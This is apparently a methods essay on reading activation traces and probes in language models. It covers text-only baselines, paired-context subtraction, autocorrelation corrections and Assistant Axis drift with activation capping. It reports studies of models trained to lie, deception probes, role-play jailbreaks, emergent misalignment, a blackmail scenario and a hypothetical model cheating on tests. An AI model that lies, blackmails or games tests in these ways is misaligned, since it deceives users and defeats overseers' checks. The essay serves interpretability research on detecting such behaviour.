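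In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) ran both baselines on a direction that separates reasoning from factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 math problems and 200 trivia questions. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether five retrieved documents contained sufficient, insufficient or conflicting evidence for answering a question. The table gives the accuracy in each study.

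| Study | Guessing | Shuffled labels | Words alone | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi | 0.500 | 0.4875 | 0.9600 | 0.9975 |
| Huq and colleagues | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.356 | 0.69 to 0.91 |

Both studies pass the shuffled-label test about equally well, and only the text-only column shows how different they are. In Nabi's data, word counts classify 384 of the 400 examples correctly, and the direction classifies 399 correctly. The direction may therefore detect little more than mathematical vocabulary. Nabi accordingly calls it a separator of the two task groups and does not claim that it represents a reasoning mechanism.

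Even the last 15 examples are weak evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. TF-IDF cannot use a word absent from its training texts, but a language model represents "hexagon" as similar to "triangle". A baseline built from the model's token embeddings, like Hollowell's for the emotion vectors, would be a fairer test of how much the words contribute.

Huq and colleagues have a stronger case because they matched their examples. They started from 2,391 questions and wrote three versions of each, one per label, always with five documents. The questions therefore cannot reveal the labels, and word counts predict them barely better than guessing. The shuffled-label figure is an average over 13 of their 16 models. They also translated the documents in 60 examples into another language and back. Two probes trained on the original wording classified 83 and 80 percent of these examples correctly, and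 the paper concludes that the probes do not depend on wording or style.

That conclusion is too strong because the matching left one difference between the versions. The researchers made the conflicting version by adding a copy of the correct document with the answer replaced, so a probe could identify that version just by detecting two nearly identical documents. Word counts would mostly not reveal this repetition, and translating both documents would preserve it. A version with two near-copies that give the same answer would separate repetition from conflict.

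A text-only baseline should also see all the text the model has seen. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed five models for facts that affect blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally. They trained the probes on seven types of scenario and tested them on the eighth, so that they could not rely on a familiar setting. For intention and obligation, accuracy approached 90 percent in the larger models. Guessing would give 50 percent, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near that level. A text-only baseline that counted sequences of three to five characters did worse than the probes at most layers in the three larger models, but the paper does not report the same for the two smallest.

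The text-only baseline used only the scenario, while the probes read an activation from just before the model gave its verdict, after it had written out its reasoning. If the model had already written "she did this deliberately", the probes might have picked up those words, which were not in the baseline's input. Adding the written reasoning to that input would remove this difference. Traces of generated text have the same problem, because the model's own earlier words are part of the input at every later token.

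The researcher can also plot each word's weight in the text-only classifier along the generated text and compare this curve with the projection trace. If both have the same peaks, the words are enough to explain them. If the trace departs from the curve, word order, formatting or length could still explain the difference, since word counts capture little of these.

Matching the examples removes such differences before learning begins, but only those the researcher thinks to match. In Nabi's first comparison, prompt length alone predicted the task with about 0.965 accuracy. Pairing prompts of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, too few to evaluate the probe. Nabi therefore drew on more datasets and balanced the lengths in bins of ten tokens, which kept 400 examples and lowered the accuracy from length alone to 0.6475. Vocabulary still revealed the task, because math problems and trivia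 questions use different words at any length. For angry and calm stories, the researcher can match vocabulary much more closely, or even compare identical words after different contexts.

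## Comparing the same tokens in different contexts

It also helps to compare traces of the same response after two different contexts. A researcher writes the response, runs the model over both texts with teacher forcing, and subtracts one trace from the other token by token. If one context is a polite request and the other an insult, the subtraction compares each comma in the response with the same comma, so the usual projection value of a comma cannot produce a peak in the difference.

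### What the subtraction removes

Call the contexts A and B. The difference at response token t is

d_t = h_t(B) · v − h_t(A) · v = (h_t(B) − h_t(A)) · v

In the five-part sum, the overall mean and the token-identity part are the same in both activations, so they cancel. The position part cancels too if the contexts have equally many tokens. This leaves

d_t = (concept part in B − concept part in A) + (remainder in B − remainder in A)

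The response tokens start from the same embeddings in both runs, so any difference at those tokens must come from attention to the context, either directly or through earlier response tokens. This holds even if the additive sum describes the model poorly.

The subtraction works on raw projections but not on cosine scores, because a cosine score divides each projection by the activation's length, which can differ between contexts. Suppose a comma's token-identity part adds 4 to the projection in both contexts, and the activation has length 50 in one and 40 in the other. It then adds 0.08 to one cosine and 0.10 to the other, so the scores differ by 0.02 even though the concept hasn't changed.

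Several things can remain in the remainder:

- The contexts may concern different topics, and attention carries the topic into the response.
- Attention may also carry over single words. If context B contains "furious", later tokens may project higher on anger even if the word was in a quotation.
- A newline in one context may become an attention sink, which changes what the response tokens attend to.
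- A comma's own contribution may depend on the context. Yan and colleagues measured large interactions of this kind in some of their small transformers, and subtraction doesn't remove them.

### Two peaks that cancel

In this invented example, the response "Well, I can wait" appears in two contexts with the same number of tokens. The user thanks the assistant for its patience in one and insults it in the other.

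| Token | After thanks | After insult | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| , | **4.4** | **5.5** | 1.1 |
| I | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| can | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| wait | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The two traces differ by about 1 at every token, so the insult raised the projection across the whole clause, with no special effect at the comma. Both traces peak on the comma, so someone who saw only the right-hand trace might mistake that peak for a response to the insult.

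A third context can test whether the insulting words alone explain the rise. Suppose the user asks the assistant to proofread a letter containing the same insult, aimed at someone else. If the trace over the response is 0.3 higher after the letter than after the thanks, then 0.7 of the original difference depends on whom the insult is aimed at. Comparing two neutral contexts also helps, because any change of context will move the trace somewhat.

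### An honest and a deceptive persona

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* made this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 306 true facts. In each pair of texts, one system prompt describes the model as an honest AI assistant and the other as a deceptive one. The user asks for a fact, and the assistant begins to state a true one, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The reply is cut off five words before its end, when the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. In the printed example, both texts have 56 tokens, so the positions match, and the probe scores only the last 7 tokens.

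An appendix colors these tokens by their scores for a single pair that was not in the training data. This illustrates the method, but one pair is not enough to show how the difference usually varies across a reply. The stronger results come from averaging scores over whole replies. On the held-out fifth of the facts, these averages separated the honest and deceptive versions perfectly (AUROC 1.000), while a difference-of-means direction read only at the last token reached 0.948.

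Since the system prompts differ in the words "honest" and "deceptive", these scores could just reflect those words. A second test makes this less likely. It places each of 27 prewritten answers after an honest and a deceptive scenario, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In one example, a sales assistant assures a customer with an allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. Only the system prompt determines whether this is true, and the deceptive prompt never uses the word "deceptive". However, the two texts in this example have 101 and 127 tokens, so the identical answers start 26 tokens apart and the comparison doesn't control for position. If the deceptive scenarios are usually longer, position could have raised the probes' scores.

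A probe can score perfectly on identical replies without detecting lying. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model is instructed to give an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and give a rival the opposite bit. In a side experiment, Jayabahu inserted fixed replies that stated no value, so the model lied in neither condition. Probes on these replies could still distinguish the two instructions, because the instruction to deceive affects the activations on later tokens whether or not a lie follows.

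### Changing the numbers in a template

The contexts can be almost identical too. One of Jayabahu's templates gives the number of items in two queues and a rule for the secret bit. For example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. Swapping the numbers makes it 1, and so does changing "fewer" to "more". Making both changes leaves it at 0. The probe reads the last token before the model's answer.

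Because the rule varies as well as the numbers, a projection can separate the prompts perfectly only if it depends on both in combination. With a single rule, a direction that tracked only which queue held the larger number would be enough.

In a Gemma 2 9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe on another version of the model could decode it by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the model computed the comparison and that the probe didn't only detect a copied number. Jayabahu also fitted a direction on two such templates and tested it on two others, where it reached 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onward. All the templates require the same comparison, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of inference.

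### Facts that change sides

The conversation study by Lampinen and colleagues, in which factual and non-factual answers swapped sides, also compares identical tokens. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions, with "yes" correct half the time, and put each one to the model (mainly Gemma 3 27B) in an empty context and again after a conversation. In each context, they filled in both possible answers and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". Some questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

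They summarized the readings in a margin, where φ is a classifier's score for an answer:

margin = Σ (φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer))

The margin removes more artifacts than a simple difference between contexts would. A long conversation moves the question to a much later position, but if this raises or lowers both answers equally, the shift cancels. The effects of the words "Yes" and "No" cancel over the balanced set. This mattered for the conversation about consciousness, which pushed all the answers somewhat toward the non-factual side. The margin also turned negative, which means that the factual answers had fallen below the non-factual ones.

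The researchers had already dealt with one confound. Their first direction, fitted in an empty context, reversed after a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so it may have tracked the answer the model was expected to give. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, with the true answers still labeled as factual. The improved direction reversed on the conversation's topic anyway, both in the conversation about consciousness and in a second one, where the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

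The model's own answers changed as well. The table shows the percentage that were factual.

| Questions | Empty context | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The contrast with general facts is the study's best control. The general questions came after the same long conversations, so length and position alone cannot explain the reversal. The contrast is imperfect, because answers about the model's identity got considerably worse after the chakra conversation. The study also counts denying qualia as the factual answer about consciousness, which is debatable, though the chakra questions avoid this problem. The topic sets may be small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 22 questions on consciousness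 and 18 on chakras.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day reversal. The researchers could not use that model for the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2 percent of those questions correctly to begin with.

### A changed view, a role or a changed direction

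The reading reversed even though the tokens were the same. The model may have changed its view of chakras during the conversation, or it may have been playing a character who believes in them. Alternatively, the direction may no longer have represented "factual" for these questions.

Several of the study's variations support the role-play explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker. A view the model had come to hold would presumably be steadier. Adding a final exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies moved the reading for the chakra conversation much of the way back. Unusual content alone does not explain the shifts in the conversations. When the model appeared to have written a story about a civilization inside the sun, the readings barely changed.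 A story about a conscious language model had more effect, but still much less than the conversations.

A fresh context is of limited help in telling whether a model was playing a role or had changed its view. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) takes a fixed answer that a model gave under an instruction and asks the same model to rate it again, showing only the question and the answer. This tests whether the original low rating depended on the instruction. But a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it would remove a changed view as well as a role. A better test is to keep the conversation and change the role, or to ask questions whose answers depend on the disputed claim.

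Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used tests of this kind on 15 historical personas in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They compared false statements that people believed in the persona's time, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves for Darwin, with false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Under persona prompts, the statements that the persona believed scored somewhat better than the others, but the difference was small and far from a reversal.

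The researchers also trained models in three ways. Persona fine-tuning used 300 in-character answers. Open Character Training used longer training to teach the model a written character description. To produce emergent misalignment, they trained the model on bad medical advice, which made it misbehave more broadly. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the shift scale, 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. "Defends" is how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged, and "reasons from it" is how often it relied on the claim in a later question.

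| Training | Shift toward true | Defends | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned persona looks like a role, since it spoke in character but usually gave up the false claim under pressure. The other two go deeper than a role. The comparison is rough because the misaligned model was tested on different claims, and its shift was measured on those that denied or praised historical atrocities. The results are also hard to reconcile with the chakra conversation, which reversed the reading without any training. The models and prompts differ, and it is unclear which difference matters.

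Testing whether the direction itself changed requires other evidence. In the chakra conversation, the old direction still sorted general facts correctly, so it had not lost its meaning altogether, but it could have stopped working for questions about chakras.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far such directions turn when a relevant passage is added to the prompt. For each statement, they took the difference between a model's activations before a true and a false completion, once with the passage and once without it. In the early layers of four models, the two differences were almost at right angles. They were most closely aligned in the middle layers but never pointed in exactly the same direction. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the difference further than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer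 of Llama 3.1 8B, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than five kinds of irrelevant text, four of them matched for length.

If the difference between true and false answers rotates by an angle θ and keeps its length, the separation along the old direction is multiplied by cos θ, which leaves half of it at 60 degrees and none at 90. The separation changes sign only beyond 90 degrees, so a smaller rotation would weaken a trace but would not explain why factual and non-factual answers swap order.

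In Jayabahu's game, a reading can reverse while the truth remains available. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials could be tracking either one. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that separates true bits from false ones with an AUROC of *a* has an AUROC of exactly 1 − *a* for the required answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, an almost complete reversal. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. It had about twice as many examples, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the true bit from the model's answer. The true bit was clearly still present, but because the prompt stated it, the probe may have read a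 stored copy that the model wasn't necessarily using.

The opposite-day examples served the same purpose in the conversation study, but opposite day is only one way the expected answer can differ from the true one. A stronger test would fit a direction on factual and non-factual answers from several role-play conversations and apply it to a conversation on a new topic. If the direction ranked the chakra answers correctly, the model would still have represented which answers were true.

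Refitting the direction in every context can also mislead. Jayabahu gave 14 instructions about rivals to Llama 3.1 8B. Probes refitted for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which looks like a large effect of the prompt. But a single direction, fitted under a reference instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

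Frozen directions can also fail. In the queue task, directions fitted where the prompt stated the bit scored as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000, so it is best to report both. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their truth probe for the misaligned model, whose truth direction had a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. The original probe gave an equal or larger shift, so that result doesn't depend on which probe is used.

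### Words the model would not have chosen

Teacher forcing also creates a problem, because a response that the model might well have written in one context may be very unlikely in the other, and this difference can affect the activations.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models predict the next token more confidently when reading their own text than when reading another model's. It also found that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct represents how surprising the latest token was, and that pushing activations toward higher surprise made the model's predictions less certain. If a concept direction overlaps with this representation, an out-of-place response will shift the trace even when the concept hasn't changed.

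One of their experiments closely resembles a paired comparison. They began the model's reply with the same words, such as "Haggis is", after two different prompts. One prompt was a request to describe haggis, and the other was a request to think of any food. In all eight subject areas, the model was less certain about the rest of its reply after the open-ended prompt. In the haggis example, it had apparently chosen another food before the reply began. The effect was reversed in the base model, which had no chat training.

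A model may also recognize forced text without mentioning it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 14 models could tell an original assistant turn from a replaced one. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of 0.80. When only asked to continue the conversation, the models almost never remarked on the replacement.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether forced text caused the reversal in the consciousness conversation. They gave Gemma nearly the same user messages but let it write its own replies. The readings still reversed in much the same way, so forced text was not the cause there.

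Where such a check isn't possible, the researcher can compare how probable the response is in each context. Another option is to take one response that the model wrote in context A and one that it wrote in context B, and run both in both contexts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trace is higher in B than in A by 1.4 on the response written in A and by 0.6 on the response written in B. If being out of place adds the same amount to the trace in either context, the effect of the context is the average, 1.0, and being out of place adds 0.4, which raises the first difference and lowers the second.

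<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out the painkiller-dose study by Sofroniew and colleagues. The researcher's note says the tool refused that paper as "not to be used" and not to be sought elsewhere, and asks you to decide; no decision was recorded. Jayabahu's queue template covers the numerical-template test instead. Earlier sections already draw on the paper, so your decision affects them too. -->

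## Deciding whether a shift in the trace is real

Suppose a researcher plots a desperation trace over 400 tokens of a model's reasoning about a program that keeps failing its tests. The first 200 tokens average 0.2 and the last 200 average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. (All numbers in this section's example are invented.) Because 400 neighboring tokens provide much less evidence than 400 independent ones, the rise of 0.6 is less convincing than it looks on the plot.

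### Two hundred tokens worth 22

If the tokens were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. The rise would then be 6 standard errors (z = 6), which would happen by chance about twice in a billion tries.

Neighboring tokens share a topic, a sentence and most of their context, so their projections are correlated. Let ρ_k be the correlation between tokens k apart. The variance of an average over n tokens is then

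(σ²/n) × (1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/n) ρ_k)

In the simplest model, the correlation shrinks by the same factor ρ with each step, so ρ_k = ρ^k. The second bracket is then close to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) for a long text, and the n tokens are worth only

n_eff = n (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, the 200 tokens on each side are worth about 22. The standard error grows to √(2/22), or 0.3, and z falls from 6 to 2. Chance alone produces a z that large about once in 22 tries.

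A real change may still have occurred, since a single trace can easily miss one. If the true shift is 0.6, a reply of this length will reach z = 2 only about half the time.

The researcher should estimate ρ on neutral replies, or within each half after subtracting that half's average. Otherwise the estimate will count a real shift as correlation.

The simple model can also make a shift look more significant than it is, because real correlations fade more slowly than ρ^k. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* measured the average dot product between standardized activations at different distances in a text. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlations had long tails that grew from layer to layer. The paper attributes these tails to features that stay active over long stretches. Removing such features lowered the correlations significantly, while removing a short-lived feature did not.

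Even a small, slowly changing component can greatly reduce the number of effectively independent tokens. Suppose the correlation between neighboring tokens in the desperation trace is still 0.8, but a tenth of the variance comes from something whose correlation fades over about 50 tokens, such as the topic. Each half then counts as only about 14 independent tokens, and z drops to 1.6. A trace from a late layer may therefore need a larger correction than one from an early layer, even if the correlation between neighboring tokens is the same in both.

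Using one formula for a whole text is also a problem because activations behave differently at different positions. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the correlations between activations depend on where in the text they are, and that the number of dimensions the activations occupy grows steadily with position. Neither happened in an artificial comparison signal constructed to have the same statistics everywhere. The safest estimate of how much a trace wanders between tokens 200 and 400 therefore comes from other replies at the same positions.

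### A break chosen after seeing the curve

The z of 2 is valid only if the researcher had a reason to split the text at token 200 before seeing the trace. More often, researchers look at the curve and split it where it seems to jump, which amounts to searching hundreds of possible breaks and keeping the one that looks largest.

Suppose the researcher checks every possible break except those in the first and last 15 percent of the text. Under the simple correlation model, a trace with no shift will contain a break with a z of at least 2, in either direction, about 30 percent of the time. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, the threshold has to be close to 3.

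A researcher can avoid relying on the model by repeating the search on neutral replies. They collect, say, 199 neutral replies, in this case about programs with no trouble in them, and search each trace for its best break by the same rule. If 58 of those traces have a break at least as large as the one in the original trace, p is 59/200, about 0.3.

When there are no suitable neutral replies, the researcher can shuffle the trace itself in blocks. They cut the 400 tokens into ten blocks of 40, put the blocks in random order, search for the best break and repeat this many times. The blocks preserve the correlation between neighbors, which shuffling single tokens would destroy. (Shuffling single tokens would bring back the misleading z of 6.)

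Block shuffling can overstate the evidence for a shift in two ways. If the topic persists for longer than a block, the shuffled traces drift too little, which makes the real one look too unusual. Shuffling also destroys the usual shape of a reply, so a high opening would count as evidence of a shift even if every reply has one. Comparing the trace with those of neutral replies avoids this second problem because they have the same opening.

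### Averages over sentences and turns

Averaging the trace over each sentence makes it much easier to read. A comma whose projection is 3 units above its neighbors' raises the average of a 25-token sentence by only 0.12. An attention sink that is 20 units too high still raises it by 0.8, more than the suspected shift, so the researcher has to exclude sinks before averaging.

Averaging the projections within each sentence adds no evidence for a shift. In the example, each half has eight sentences of 25 tokens, and the sentence averages have a standard deviation of about 0.54. Comparing the eight averages in one half with the eight in the other gives a z of 2.2, or nearly 2 after correcting for the small correlation that remains between neighboring sentences.

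Averaging also keeps any artifact that a whole passage shares. Suppose brackets, symbols and indentation project 1.5 units higher than ordinary words, and make up 10 percent of the tokens in the first half of the reasoning and 50 percent in the second half, where the model starts to write code. The average then rises by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is the entire shift. A numbered list or a change of language can have the same effect. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that, for a direction that measures how close a model is to its default persona, thresholds calibrated on English text did not transfer to other languages.

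There is good evidence that activations averaged over many tokens contain more information about meaning than activations at single tokens. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions and recorded its activations over the first 128 tokens of each reply. They tested whether captions of similar images had similar activations. The match was better for the average over the reply than for the activation at any single position or the average over the prompt (0.410 for the reply average against 0.184 for the prompt average, where 1 is a perfect match), even though the prompt contained the caption.

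In the same study, the match rose and fell in phases that were similar from reply to reply: a generic preamble, a repetition of the prompt, a passage of recall, and then the description. Starting a reply with "Let me recall what I know" produced a sharp spike, although the phrase doesn't describe a scene. Wang and colleagues measured similarity across many captions, not projections onto a concept direction, but if a concept direction overlaps with whatever changes between phases, its trace will shift at the same points in every reply.

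The phases disappeared when a different model read the text. The neutral replies for a baseline should therefore come from the model under study, since another model's text might not show the phases the baseline is meant to capture.

The choice of tokens to average may matter less than the choice of examples used to learn the direction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the wording of the system prompts, the statements, the layer and the tokens averaged. Each probe was trained to distinguish system prompts that called for honesty from ones that called for deception, with the same true statement as the reply in both cases. The wording of the system prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variance in how well the probes detected deception elsewhere, and the choice of tokens explained 0.6 percent. In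 Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0 and 0.3 percent.

These percentages describe differences between probes, so they don't justify interpreting single tokens. But they do suggest repeating the trace with directions learned from differently worded examples as a further check. On one set of lies told under pressure, the probe trained with the standard wording had an AUROC of 0.374. It tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than the lies, so its trace could have fallen just as the model began to lie. A probe trained with prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same set.

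### Whose state the trace follows

A trace can jump when one speaker stops and another starts. Sofroniew and colleagues tested eight conversations in which a caring reply would differ in emotional tone from the user's message, such as one where the user dismisses recurring chest pains. Readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon just before the reply correlated at only 0.11. The reading for the "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user felt.

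The reading can switch from one person to another within a single speaker's turn. For example, when a sentence described one person as calm and another as afraid, then mentioned both again, the readings in later layers followed whichever person the current word referred to. A rise on the word "her" may therefore concern the person being talked about rather than the speaker.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that would follow one speaker's emotion all the time, even when it wasn't relevant to the words. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character hid an emotion, discussed something neutral or wrote a story. It picked the right one of 15 emotions in 39 to 83 percent of held-out cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But the highest-scoring passages in ordinary documents had little discernible emotion, so the classifier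 had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. They suggest that a lasting emotional state, if one exists, may be nonlinear, or that the model may store it in the information that attention looks up from earlier tokens.

A small experiment supports the second possibility for personas. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to speak as a conscious being. In one version, they held the model near its default persona only while it was writing its replies. The readings on those replies changed as intended, but the readings on the user's messages were nearly identical in both versions, so the persona active in the replies hardly affected them.

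They then edited the stored attention information from the model's earlier replies without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a ghost in the machine every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. The persona seems to reach the next reply at least partly through what attention retrieves from earlier replies, even though the trace doesn't show the persona between replies. Both experiments are preliminary, and the first used a single conversation.

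Researchers should compare replies with replies and user messages with user messages. If a trace falls when a user message begins and rises again with the next reply, neither movement is evidence of a change in the model. In the debugging example, a test report pasted into the middle of the reasoning would be text from another source, so the researcher should leave it out of both averages.

### The Assistant Axis

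The most complete evidence for a real shift over a conversation comes from Lu and colleagues, whose Assistant Axis measures how close a model is to its default persona. They measured drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four topics (coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI), with up to 15 turns per conversation. They averaged the activations over the model's own tokens in each turn, then averaged across conversations, and then projected the result onto the axis.

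All three models drifted away from the default persona in conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI but stayed close to it in coding conversations, so position alone can't explain the drift. The pattern held with each of the three models that played the user. Using only the model's own tokens also rules out jumps between speakers as the cause.

It is less clear how much of the drift reflects anything beyond the words in the conversation. Lu and colleagues predicted where each reply would fall on the axis from an embedding of the user message before it, a vector that summarizes the message's meaning. These predictions explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance, so a model's position mostly follows the latest message, and a steady decline may reflect a user who becomes steadily more emotional. The same embeddings explained only 10 percent of the variance in the change from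 one reply to the next, but that figure is hard to interpret because the change also depends on the previous user message, which the regression left out.

The drift analysis compares the Assistant Axis with only one other direction, the main axis of variation among the characters the model plays. Projections onto that direction drift in much the same way, but its cosine with the Assistant Axis is above 0.71 at the layer used, so it is closer to a second version of the same measurement than to a control. The analysis doesn't include random directions, shuffled labels or a baseline that uses only the text of the replies. We therefore don't know how much projections onto an arbitrary direction would have differed between conversations about grief and about Python.

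The link to behavior strengthens the case that the shift is real. Lu and colleagues gave the models 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The farther the first reply was from the default persona, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. However, the role was still in the context when the harmful request came, so it could have caused both the reading and the compliance. The role also matters beyond its position on the axis, since "demon" led to more harmful replies than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the default.

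In one of their conversations, Qwen was told to play a broker of inside information. It started far from the default persona and consistently answered unethical questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position was back in the normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

Fifteen turns is short compared with current use. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested behavior at 12 points along a coding session of 9,643 steps and found substantial drift in some models, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Answers to simple factual questions, used as a control, showed almost none. The flat traces in short coding conversations therefore don't establish that coding keeps a model in its default persona indefinitely.

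### What an intervention adds

All the evidence so far could be correlation. To test for causation, Lu and colleagues limited how far the model could move along the axis, which they call activation capping. At each token and at several layers, they replaced the activation h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis and τ is a threshold. If τ is 2 and a token projects at 1.4, the formula adds 0.6 along v and brings the projection up to 2. A token at 2.3 doesn't change.

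With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that use a role to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60 percent, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The capped models also gave more careful answers in replays of conversations where the models had originally encouraged delusions or social withdrawal. Position on this axis therefore influences behavior.

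This test still doesn't isolate the effect of drift. The threshold was close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably changed many tokens in replies that hadn't drifted. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings from many candidates, apparently using the same tests, so the 60 percent may be somewhat too high. Capping along the related character axis worked less well, but they don't report capping along random directions.

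*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used stricter controls for steering. At 109 settings, adding a learned direction moved the intended behavior by 0.124 on average. The paper compared this with random directions of the same length, directions learned from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned direction did. All three controls had effects near zero.

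A different control is needed when the outcome is itself a projection. Adding 0.6 v to an activation raises its projection onto v by 0.6 by arithmetic alone, and adding any direction with a positive cosine to v also raises it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used 40 random features to estimate how far a push along a direction moves later layers along a persona axis, given the direction's cosine with that axis, and counted only the movement beyond this estimate.

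Negative results also need care. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) notes that nobody verified whether the projections in its capping test stayed above the threshold. Without that check, a lack of effect is only weak evidence about whether the axis matters.

Even a successful intervention doesn't validate every movement in a trace. In the blackmail scenario, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering toward "desperate" substantially increased blackmail and steering away from it reduced it, so the direction can influence what the model does. But the trace also rises on the executive's email, and we can't tell from the steering result which peaks concern the assistant.

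The size of the intervention also matters. The steering vectors were up to a tenth as long as a typical activation. If activations in the debugging example have length 60, the longest of these vectors would add 6 units, ten times the suspected shift of 0.6. A behavior that responds to steering of that size may not respond at all to the shift. The more relevant test removes only the suspected shift, at the tokens where it occurred, and compares the result with the effect of equally small changes along random directions.

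### From the cheapest check to the strongest

In the debugging example, the first four checks use only the reply itself and some neutral replies. The fifth requires new replies and a break that the researcher chooses in advance, here the sentence reporting that the test has failed again. Each reply then counts as one observation, so correlation between tokens no longer distorts the test. Suppose the average rise over 20 replies is 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between replies. The standard error is then 0.6/√20 = 0.13, and the rise is 3.4 standard errors.

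| Check | Result in the example | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark speakers, quotations, code, lists and changes of language | One speaker; more code in the second half | The curve rises by 0.6 within one speaker's text |
| 2. Leave out sinks and extreme coordinates | The rise is now 0.58 | A few huge values did not cause it |
| 3. Correct for correlation and repeat the search on neutral replies | z = 2, p = 0.3 | This reply alone does not establish a shift |
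| 4. Subtract the usual values for each token and position | The rise is now 0.45 | About a fifth of the remaining rise came from code and position |
| 5. Write 20 new replies with the break fixed in advance | Average rise of 0.45, z = 3.4 | The rise recurs in this situation |
| 6. Compare with random, shuffled and related directions | p = 0.03 and p = 0.01; frustration rises by 0.40 | The rise is unusual, but it may be frustration |
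| 7. Score the same replies by their words alone | The word score rises too | The text becomes more desperate or frustrated |
| 8. Run the same closing text after a passed and a failed test | 0.25 higher after the failure | The model represents the failure beyond the current words |
| 9. Make it another person's program that fails | Only 0.05 higher | Most of the difference concerns the model's own task |
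| 10. Remove 0.20 along v from the second half | The model cheats on the test in 18 percent of runs instead of 30; with random directions, in 27 to 32 percent | A movement of this size affects this behavior |

The checks a researcher needs depend on the claim. The first seven are enough for finding desperate passages in a large collection of transcripts, where it doesn't matter whether the words explain the trace. A claim about the model's stance also requires the eighth and ninth, and the rise must last through the rest of the reply. The tenth is needed only for claims about the shift's effects.

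The effect shrinks from 0.6 to 0.20 over the course of the checks, and 0.20 is the number to report as a possible stance shift. Because of the sixth check, the plot should label the result as a shift toward "frustration or desperation" unless frustration behaves differently in the later checks.
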